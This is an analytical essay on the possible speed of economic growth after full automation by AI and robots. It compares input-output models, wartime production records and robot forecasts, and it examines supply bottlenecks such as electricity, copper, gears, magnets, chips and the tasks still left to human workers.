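This conclusion depends on full automation. Jones and Tonetti study models in which people still do some tasks, and these "weak links" limit what the rest can achieve. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as they did. On this view, growth would speed up only gradually as machines took over more tasks.

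Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That growth would take 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 14 months each, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks need rare skills, such as diagnosing faults in a chip plant, the shortage would come much sooner.

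### Imports and hidden shortages

Binder sets trade to zero, as though the United States made everything it uses. The tables include an industry's purchases regardless of origin, so a machine builder's bearings count the same whether they come from Ohio or Japan. In the model, US factories expand to supply all the bearings at the costs typical of their category. The calculation therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the country could make everything it needs. This is a serious weakness for estimating how fast one country could grow without trade, but a much smaller one for the world as a whole, which makes everything it uses.

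Dollar categories can also hide goods that are cheap but hard to replace. Suppose every $1,000 machine contains a $5 part from a single supplier, which can double its output only once every three years. The part makes up 0.5% of the machine's cost, and the tables count it in a larger category. But machine production could not keep doubling faster than every three years unless engineers redesigned the machine to work without the part or someone else learned to make it. Even a separate entry for the part would not reveal the problem if the supplier lacked experience or trained staff rather than capital.

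When a reader of the series raised this objection about chip-making, Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital, and that producers can make up for long delays by building more capacity in advance. By the lag formula, an economy growing at a rate of 0.6 a year must start six times as much of a product with a three-year lag as it would with no lag, because the economy becomes six times as large in that time. For a product that makes up 1% of capital, this adds only about 5% to the cost of expansion. But the economy still has to start six times as many plants and have enough specialists to build them. Binder acknowledges not having examined chips in detail, and says the model could be missing such a bottleneck because it is hidden within a larger industry.

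### Average methods on a much larger scale

Each entry in the tables is an average for 2017, and the calculation assumes that it stays the same however large the industry becomes. Some evidence suggests that this assumption works over a few years. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who had developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

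Leontief projected an economy with broadly familiar proportions, but in Binder's economy the machinery industry's share of output is 16 times as large as it is now. Today's machinery makers produce tractors and packaging machines as well as the tools and furnaces needed for rapid expansion, and the two groups of products may require different amounts of capital to make. New plants would also have to use poorer sites and less experienced suppliers. But Binder also leaves out the savings that usually come with larger volumes, and these would speed up growth. We can't tell from the tables which effect is larger.

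Binder describes the result as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects technology to improve. For the methods in the table, however, it is an upper bound, because it assumes that every industry expands in exactly the right proportions and no plant is delayed by a missing part.

### Who would want the output

Some readers object that companies make things because customers want them, and nobody would want a new car every other day. Factory owners who expected to run out of customers would stop building well before the shops were full.

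Binder answers that demand could absorb a great deal of growth, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without counting new kinds of goods. This is a good reply for only the first few years, since a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take less than four years at 14 months each.

For growth beyond that, the argument depends more on rivalry between states and companies. Binder argues that a country with an automated economy could outproduce any rival in weapons, and that a two-year head start would mean four times the production if output doubled every year. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a 2026 interview, he adds that competition makes a deliberate choice of slow growth unstable. An arms race could absorb almost any quantity of machinery, but input-output tables contain no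 evidence about whether one would happen, which is a political question. Grilo (2026), in a forum post sharing the interview under the same title, similarly objects that Binder's work as a whole shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

Binder treats slow adoption and regulation as delays rather than barriers. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build them in another, and if the United States did without them, China might not. A worldwide agreement would have to hold in every country with enough industry to start building them, and each country would know that it could become far richer within a few years by breaking the agreement.

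## Records of real industrial growth, and the changeover from today's economy

Nobody has seen an economy grow at the rates Binder calculates from the input-output tables, but records show how fast real industries have grown when demand was strong. In the Second World War, output of some weapons and materials doubled every 5 to 13 months. In peacetime, the world's stock of industrial robots took almost seven years to double. In Binder's model of the changeover from today's economy to rapid growth, electricity takes between two and seven years to double for the first time.

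### Robots in peacetime

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock grew by 9% that year, and at that rate it would double again in eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 410,000, so about a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. China's stock grew faster, doubling from 1 million to 2 million between 2021 and 2024, according to China Daily (2025).

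Newer kinds of robot have grown faster than established ones, as figures from Denain and Rivière show:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

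Smartphones, electric cars and solar panels each doubled roughly every two years when they were growing fastest, a rate between those of the four-legged robots and the drones.

Estimates of humanoid output differ widely. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure of about 16,000, in line with Denain and Rivière, while Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but its count includes only robots over 140 centimetres tall that are meant for commercial and professional work.

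For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 humanoids, Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's much higher figure for China alone. The first three counts are 3.7 to 5.3 times those of a year earlier, which means a doubling every five or six months.

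Growth may since have slowed a little. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling time of just under seven months.

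Sales revenue can grow much more slowly than the number of robots. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped over 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with over 5,000 in all of 2025, according to Fortune. But according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), its revenue for the first nine months rose by only 56%, which is a doubling every 19 months. Unitree also sells four-legged robots, so the revenue figure covers more than humanoids.

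Few of these humanoids work in manufacturing. Counterpoint Research estimates that 13% of those shipped in the first half of 2026, or roughly 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing, while over 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. TechNode puts the share for industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, perhaps because it counts paid entertainment as commercial. The International Federation of Robotics says that current humanoids often need a person to control them remotely. So shipments are growing rapidly, but not yet because robots are helping to make more robots.

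### What happens when demand jumps

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed money would hardly be a constraint, but human engineers, managers and factory workers would still run the expansion. They collected cases where war had caused a sudden jump in demand, and compared the growth of yearly output before and after the jump. The last column converts their figures into doubling times.

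| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
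| Drones flown by video link, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

The figure of 1.32-fold growth a year for drones is hard to reconcile with the report's own account of small workshops expanding to make more than 2 million drones a year. At that rate, even a tenfold increase would take about eight years.

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. They apply the same factors to robots. Output of wheeled robots now grows 1.22-fold a year. A factor of 1.4 would raise this to 1.71-fold, doubling output every 16 months, and a factor of 2.2 would double it every 8 months. The same calculation gives doubling times of 10 to 20 months for robotic arms. Denain and Rivière summarise the range for mature types of robot as 10 to 16 months, and give 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots.

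The range of 10 to 16 months is a projection, and none of the mature types has recently grown nearly that fast. The method multiplies every product's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the growth rate g. Even an industry that had not been growing would start to double every 11 to 25 months. The estimate for mature robots therefore depends mostly on a handful of wartime cases, and only slightly on how fast robot production is growing now.

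### Ten million humanoids a year

To forecast humanoid production, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They expect growth to slow to a doubling every nine months before then, and output to reach about 200,000 humanoids a year. Production in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 64,000 a year, so it could reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 by doubling every ten months. Wartime growth would then bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

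They also make a second estimate, from the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of components, and it comes out lower:

| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | Assessment by Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | would need things to go unusually well |

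The second estimate is lower mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed production. Forecasts that assume no jump in demand are lower still. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, a third of the low end of the "clearly achievable" range.

The factories themselves would not be an enormous project. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

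Construction time depends heavily on the country. Denain and Rivière expect a new factory with unlimited funding to take six to nine months in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing US car plant can take six to ten months. Their best example of fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Binder gives 168 days (five and a half months) for the same plant, but that probably covers the building and not all the work of getting the production line running. If builders use materials at a steady rate, eight months of construction corresponds to an average construction lag of only four months. But builders may not be able to finish a thousand plants at once as quickly as they can finish one with all of Chinese industry to supply them.

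### Why these records set no limits

Rapid growth in one product doesn't establish how fast a whole economy can grow. Wartime manufacturers hired workers from other industries and bought steel, electricity and machine tools from suppliers that did not have to grow as fast. They also took over existing factories. Suppose a country has one aircraft plant and 63 car plants of the same size. By converting one car plant, then two, then four and so on, it can double aircraft production six times without building a new factory. The seventh doubling requires 64 new ones, which nobody could foresee from the aircraft production figures alone.

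Synthetic rubber may be a better guide, because the United States started with almost no such industry. Denain and Rivière note that building it took four years, despite massive government funding and wartime urgency. But its builders could still get equipment from the rest of the US economy.

An economy with plentiful robot workers might expand its industries faster than any on record, because it would avoid two problems that slowed growth in the past. The stock of industrial robots took seven years to double because factories had no use for more robots at the prices and abilities of the time, and wartime factories had to find and train people. Forecasters can use the records to test some of their assumptions, such as how quickly builders can finish a factory, but they still need to calculate how all the industries would grow together.

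### Starting from today's industries

Binder makes that calculation in the second part of the series to find how long the United States would take to reach the mix of industries that allows maximum growth.

Binder starts with a simple model in which investors use a fixed share of GDP to build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years; if they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector can make up the difference by doubling seven times.

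The main model covers 71 industries, not the 398 used for the maximum growth rate, because it is much harder to calculate. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much each industry should produce and which industries should get new capital. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. In the model, people's consumption stays at today's level, trade continues as it is, and robots and AI have already replaced all human workers.

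The best plan would be nearly the same whether the planner wanted more electricity, more shoes or anything else. The economy would first shift towards the fastest-growing mix of industries, then grow with that mix, and switch to the desired product only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the fast road even when it is out of the way.

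In the model, output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, the industry that supplies electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth:

| Operating hours | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling | Third doubling | Doubling time at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
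| Emergency hours | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate. Longer hours nearly halve the time to the first doubling. Power companies already run for most of the week, so most of this gain must come from the factories and construction crews that build new power stations.

### Why the first doubling is slow

Machinery and metals together make up less than 2% of US output, so doubling them takes few resources. Utilities are already large, and each extra unit of electricity needs a lot of capital. The machinery and metals industries are too small at first to build this capital quickly, so the planner expands them before expanding the power supply.

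An invented example shows how long this takes. Suppose a country has 100 units of capital in power stations and 5 in the industries that build capital. Each unit in the building industries can make one new unit a year, for either purpose. If these industries made only power stations, the power supply would take 20 years to double. If they first spent three years expanding themselves, with each new unit put to work immediately, they would grow 20-fold, to 100 units. They could then build 100 units of power stations in one more year, so the first doubling would take four years.

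The second doubling requires 200 more units of power stations, but the building industries now start with 100 units instead of 5. They can double in size over another eight months and then finish the power stations in a further year. The second doubling therefore takes 1.7 years, less than half as long as the first. The example leaves out wear and the electricity that the building industries use, but it has the same pattern as Binder's results.

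In the early years, machine shops and steel mills would probably multiply while the power supply grew slowly, so electricity statistics would be a late sign of the changeover.

### Houses, shops and cars

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Much of this is housing, offices, shops and hospitals, and a rapidly growing economy would need proportionally far fewer of them. Turning some of them into factories might save time.

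Binder tests this by letting the planner demolish or convert existing capital and recover part of its value. Even when the recoverable share is unrealistically high, utilities double only a few months sooner. People still live in the houses and use the hospitals, so the planner can't take them without lowering living standards. Spare buildings are mostly the wrong kind of capital, since an empty house contains none of the machine tools or generators that the economy lacks.

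Wartime governments gained more from conversion because they wanted products that car factories could make after some refitting. Binder also allows for people postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars, which would free their manufacturers for other work. This makes almost no difference, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

### Construction lags and saving

The times so far assume that new capital starts work at once and that people's consumption never rises. Binder relaxes both assumptions at emergency hours. The first column below shows the largest share of GDP that the economy may invest. In the early years, the economy invests less if necessary to keep consumption from falling below today's level.

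| Share of GDP invested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long if the economy invests 50% and the lag is half a year, but the difference is smaller if it invests only 30%.

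The lag matters more here than it did for the maximum growth rate, because the planner must build in stages. New machine shops must open before they can equip steel mills and power stations, and each stage adds a delay. An average lag of one year corresponds to projects that take about two years, the usual time for a Western factory. The bottom row is therefore a reasonable guess for a country that automated its workforce but still built at Western speeds, although it is probably too slow for equipment, which arrives sooner than buildings do.

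Investing more than about 70% of GDP does not speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital are already expanding as fast as they can, leaving no more capital to buy with extra savings. Competition between countries could push them to invest more, but it could not shorten the changeover indefinitely.

### Where the model goes beyond the records

In the first stage of the model, machinery and metals double within months. This speed has precedents in the Second World War, when US production of tanks, fighters and synthetic rubber doubled every five to eight months. But in the model whole industries grow this fast, including those that supply each other. A wartime tank factory could get more steel by outbidding a car maker, but if every user of steel is expanding, the extra steel has to come from new mills.

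The model departs furthest from experience in electricity. Fast-developing countries have sometimes doubled their economic output in a little under ten years. With half of GDP invested and a half-year lag, utilities in Binder's model double in 4.3 years and then again in 2.3. The second doubling means growth of about 35% a year in one of the largest and most capital-intensive industries. None of Denain and Rivière's cases comes close to testing this, because each concerns a product that used a small part of the economy's power.

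Binder checks the model against Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. At emergency hours, the model has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which Binder finds broadly comparable. This is a useful check that the early numbers are not absurd, but the range is itself a forecast, based on how far suppliers of robot parts could expand after a jump in demand. It also covers only robots, which are a small and easily expanded part of Binder's economy, so it provides no evidence about slower parts such as power stations.

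Unlike real investors, the planner also knows in advance exactly what every industry will need. Binder expects some delay before investors commit to rapid growth, and further delay while builders learn to use automated methods. But companies may have started to expand machinery and power production before full automation arrives, which would shorten the changeover. The model includes neither the delays nor the early expansion, and Binder does not estimate which would have the larger effect.

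## Which parts of the supply chain would have to close

Binder's model of the changeover assumes that the economy can make more of anything it uses, so the model's planner can expand all 71 industries. A real robot economy would at first need many inputs it could not make, perhaps including advanced chips, precision gears and the work of people who repair machines. These are open inputs, which means their supply depends on someone outside the loop of robots and factories. To close an input, the robot economy has to make it and increase production as fast as everything else grows.

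### A test for open inputs

How much an open input limits growth depends on how far its supply can stretch, how fast that supply grows, and whether something else can replace it. Let Y be the robot economy's output, u the amount of the input that each unit of output requires, and S the available supply. The economy can't use more than there is, so uY ≤ S, or

Y ≤ S / u

If supply grows at a rate s and the amount used per unit falls at a rate e, then S/u grows at s + e. Output can grow faster than this while there is unused supply, but not indefinitely. In the long run,

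g ≤ s + e

The term e accounts for substitutes. If engineers find a complete replacement for the input, u falls to zero and the limit disappears. If the robot economy makes the input itself, s rises to match g.

The time before the limit binds depends on f, the share of the supply that the robot economy uses at the start:

t = ln(1/f) / (g − s − e)

If the loop uses a twentieth of a fixed supply, output can grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before the loop needs the whole supply. The table shows how many doublings are possible for an economy that doubles every year.

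| Share of supply used at the start | s + e = 0 | s + e = 0.10 a year | s + e = 0.35 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A twentieth | 4.3 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| A thousandth | 10.0 | 11.6 | 20.1 |
| **Doubling time after the limit binds** | no further doublings | 6.9 years | 2.0 years |

A plentiful supply delays the limit but doesn't change the growth rate afterwards. The lunar factory that imported a fixed tonnage of parts each year is an example of the first column.

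The starting share depends on what is growing. A small automated sector might use only a thousandth of a country's electricity, but the whole economy already uses all of it, so it would need more from the start to double.

The supply of minerals and fuels is the total amount in the ground. That total doesn't grow, so s is zero, and exponential growth can continue only if the amount used per unit of output keeps falling. Mined copper stays in use, and recyclers can recover most of it, but burned oil is gone. An economy that kept burning the same amount of oil per unit of output would use about as much in each doubling as in all the earlier doublings combined.

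### Oil

People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's machines, buildings and infrastructure. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of that capital. At 500 billion barrels each, they would use all the remaining oil, leaving none for transport or chemicals.

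With those other uses included, Binder calculates that doubling the economy once would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil. Known resources are enough for one doubling but not two. Natural gas would last longer, since an economy ten times as large would need about 675 trillion cubic metres and 790 trillion remain. Coal could support far more growth, but burning it would do enormous damage to the climate.

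Oil can't become a closed input, because robots can't replenish oil reserves. They could make liquid fuels from coal or gas, but switching to electricity is a more lasting solution. Electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fossil fuel. Even so, full electrification would raise electricity demand by 42%, on top of the increase from economic growth.

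### Electricity

Solar panels, batteries and reactors need more capital per unit of energy than the present mix of power stations, so a fully electric economy would grow more slowly. Binder recalculates the maximum growth rate as if a single technology supplied the entire grid. The doubling times below assume emergency operating hours and exclude construction lags and consumption.

| Source of electricity | Doubling time at 2023 costs | Doubling time at projected 2035 costs |
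|---|---|---|
| Present mix, with fossil fuels | 11 months | not calculated |
| Solar without storage | 14 months | 11 months |
| Wind | 15 months | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 16 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 months | 17 months |

Solar power without storage looks nearly as good as fossil fuel, but factories would have to stop at night. Four hours of battery storage would not last until morning, so a reliable solar grid would probably slow growth more than the table suggests. In the later essay, Binder puts the resulting doubling time closer to two years than one.

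A simpler check on these figures is the energy payback time of a power source, which is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. In an example from Part 4 of the series, a panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. As with a robot's payback time, one divided by this figure is the maximum growth rate of the panels and of anything that depends on them.

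Electricity is by far the slowest industry to reproduce in an all-solar economy. Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, which limits growth to one doubling about every eight months. Counting the steel, glass, machinery and labour that a power industry also needs raises the payback time to 1.6 years and the minimum doubling time to 13 months. In Part 4's table, machine tools have a payback time of 29 days, and all the other industries take less than about three weeks.

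The limit might fall a long way with better technology. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketches a system of thin panels designed to last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. It would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. Its minimum doubling time is 16 days, counting the factories that build it and the delays in supplying them. The design exists only on paper, relies on a type of solar cell not yet in large-scale use, and covers only the energy system. Even if energy were free, the whole economy would not double in 16 days. In a version of the model based on present methods and fossil fuels, free energy shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half.

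The new panels would also introduce open inputs. A system large enough to supply the world's present energy use, about 18 terawatts, would need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes, enough for about two doublings. Caesium reserves would allow fewer than two. Producers could extract more iodine from seawater at higher cost, but caesium would need a substitute, and Binder thinks finding one should be possible.

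### Copper and other metals

Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in wires, pipes and machines. Another 5 to 6 billion tonnes may remain, including undiscovered deposits. Copper in use could therefore grow seven- or eightfold (about three doublings) if the economy kept using it in the same proportions.

The cost would rise well before that. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that mining capital rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

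| Size of the economy | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

These increases would barely affect overall growth, because copper mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed 20 times as much capital as they do now, the maximum growth rate at emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

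That calculation applies only while there is ore to mine. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary silicate minerals rather than concentrated in separate mineral grains that miners can sort from the crushed rock. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy more than ten times today's size would be close to that threshold.

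Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so ore would not run short, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing copper would therefore increase demand for electricity, as replacing oil would.

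Iron is much less of a problem. The richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest, and Binder estimates that mines would need at most 40% more capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large. Growth in steel output would depend on how quickly the economy built mills and supplied them with energy.

### Machine tools and bearings

Machine tools are the lathes, mills and grinders that shape metal parts, including parts for other machine tools. Based on the payback time in Part 4, the industry could double in about 20 days if nothing else held it back. But the initial stock is too small, and Binder expects investors to bid against one another for it in the first years.

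A robot economy would therefore have to start making its own machine tools almost immediately. If it bought them from conventional factories, it could grow only as fast as those factories did, and few other inputs could replace the tools.

Bearings look much easier if we consider only robots. Denain and Rivière put world production in the tens of billions a year and conclude that it could easily absorb a hundredfold increase in robot production. If a humanoid contains 100 bearings and the world makes 20 billion a year, that would be enough for 200 million humanoids annually, about 3,000 times as many as are made now, or nearly 12 doublings.

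However, every pump, vehicle and electric motor also contains bearings, so the whole economy would need twice as many after its first doubling rather than its twelfth. Cameras, batteries and wiring are also plentiful compared with the needs of robots, but not with those of an economy several times today's size. Component counts therefore show which parts would limit the early robot industry, but not which would limit the economy later.

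### Gears, screws and magnets for robots

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number in a typical humanoid. The result is the largest number of humanoids that the component's existing suppliers could support each year if they sold only to humanoid makers. The last column shows how many times humanoid production could double from its rate in the third quarter of 2026 before reaching that limit.

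| Component | Humanoids a year that present supply could support | Doublings from 64,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 3.0 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 4.0 |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 4.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 4.6 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 6.1 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Small electric motors spin fast but with little force, so the reducer lowers the speed and raises the force enough to lift a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Roller screws do a similar job where a limb needs a straight push, by turning the motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

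Reducer makers' current plans imply that output will double roughly every two years, a growth rate of 0.35 a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months and each robot used the same number of reducers, demand would overtake supply in about two years, at around a million humanoids a year. Humanoid production could then double only every two years. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to respond much faster to a jump in demand, increasing output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chip-making.

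Design changes could raise or lower the number of reducers each robot needs. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, in each hand. If other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If it tripled, reducer output would have to double about 1.6 times just to supply the same number of robots. But with better software, robots with simple grippers can already do some precise work, and warehouses may need nothing more than that.

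Motors also need magnets, and the strongest ones contain rare-earth elements. The scarcest of these is dysprosium, which makes up 2–4% of magnets designed for high temperatures and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so to get enough dysprosium for five or ten times as many magnets, producers would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths, most of which nobody would want. Binder estimates that dysprosium mining would need four times as much capital per tonne in an economy five times today's size, and seven times as much in one ten times the size. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors using them would be heavier or weaker, which would be less of a problem in factory machines than in a humanoid's arm.

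### The dispute over chips

Robots could probably learn to cut gears using the same machine tools that make the rest of the economy's machinery. Chips are harder to make because their supply chain is longer and more specialised. Readers of Binder's Part 1 argued about whether chip production would stop rapid growth. One thought that doubling the output of advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. That reader argued that suppliers in such a complex industry need years to expand, and that extra money can't always speed this up.

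An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant makes the most detailed case for this position in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. A leading-edge plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the smallest features. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. ASML's suppliers of precision optics and other parts would have to expand too.

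After the equipment arrives, engineers still have to find out why some chips fail. Production involves thousands of steps, and a change at one can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through the plant, so experiments are slow. A new leading-edge process has usually needed one to two years of them. The engineer argues that AI could analyse the results much faster but would still have to run the wafers. Robots would add little inside the plants because machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair.

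The engineer concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17–18%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of 5.3. Under the open-input rule, an economy that needed a fixed number of advanced chips per unit of output could double no faster than chip capacity does.

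The estimate is explicitly a guess based on experience, and it covers only the next two or three years. One new plant takes about that long to build, so robots would have almost no time in that period to build more factories for ASML and its suppliers. The estimate is good evidence that chip production would respond slowly at first, but weak evidence about how fast it could grow ten years later.

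Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the capital. At Part 1's central estimate of 130 workers per server, replacing all roughly 160 million US workers would take 1.2 million servers. The servers and their data centres would cost about $520 billion, or 1.5% of the country's productive capital. An economy could afford to pay much more for such a small share of its equipment.

Many chips are also older types, because motor controllers, power supplies and most sensors don't need the smallest features. Another participant in the discussion thought older types would be much easier to make in large numbers because they don't require extreme ultraviolet machines. Older chips could also run AI systems, but less efficiently. The servers for 160 million workers would draw about 15 gigawatts, or 150 gigawatts if older chips used ten times as much power for the same work. That is around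 a third of average US electricity use, a heavy burden that the economy could meet by building more power stations.

The need for chips per worker might also fall. If advanced chip output grew 18% a year, an economy growing at Binder's rate of 0.59 would have to halve its use of those chips per unit of output every 20 months. The falling cost of running AI makes this plausible for a time. But if AI workers needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the economy would reach the limit 6.6 doublings sooner, possibly at the very start.

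The dispute therefore depends on how much computing an AI worker needs and how quickly a determined effort could reproduce the specialised suppliers. Neither side has measured that speed. Part 4 acknowledges that chips, robots and vehicles could hold back growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer.

### Work that still needs people

Human labour is another open input, and its supply hardly grows. Binder's figure of 20-fold growth when people still do one task in 20 follows from the same arithmetic. If every product requires 20 tasks and 100 workers are divided equally among them, five people do each task. Once machines do 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can do the last one, so output can rise 20-fold.

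After that, growth depends on how fast people become more productive at the remaining task and how fast machines take over parts of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, concentrate on this stage. They combine the output of different tasks, Yᵢ, into total output with the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks produce 2 units, total output is 1. Raising the first to 200 units brings the total only to 1.98, and even an infinite amount would bring it only to 2, because the slower task is a "weak link" that limits total output.

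In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines never take over a small set of tasks. In that case, wages eventually absorb all of national income, and growth per person falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. That rate would probably be very low, judging by the March version's estimate that all improvements other than better machines, including those in people's own productivity, contributed about −0.1% a year to growth in US private business after 1950. The open-input rule leads to the same conclusion, since a workforce that neither grows nor improves allows no long-run growth.

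Jones and Tonetti also simulate continued automation. If it follows its historical pattern, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. Both results rely on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call heroic.

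The two sides mostly agree about what a weak link does but disagree about how long the last ones would remain. Binder assumes engineers would automate them during the 4.3 doublings. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the historical rate, which machines capable of all human work might greatly exceed.

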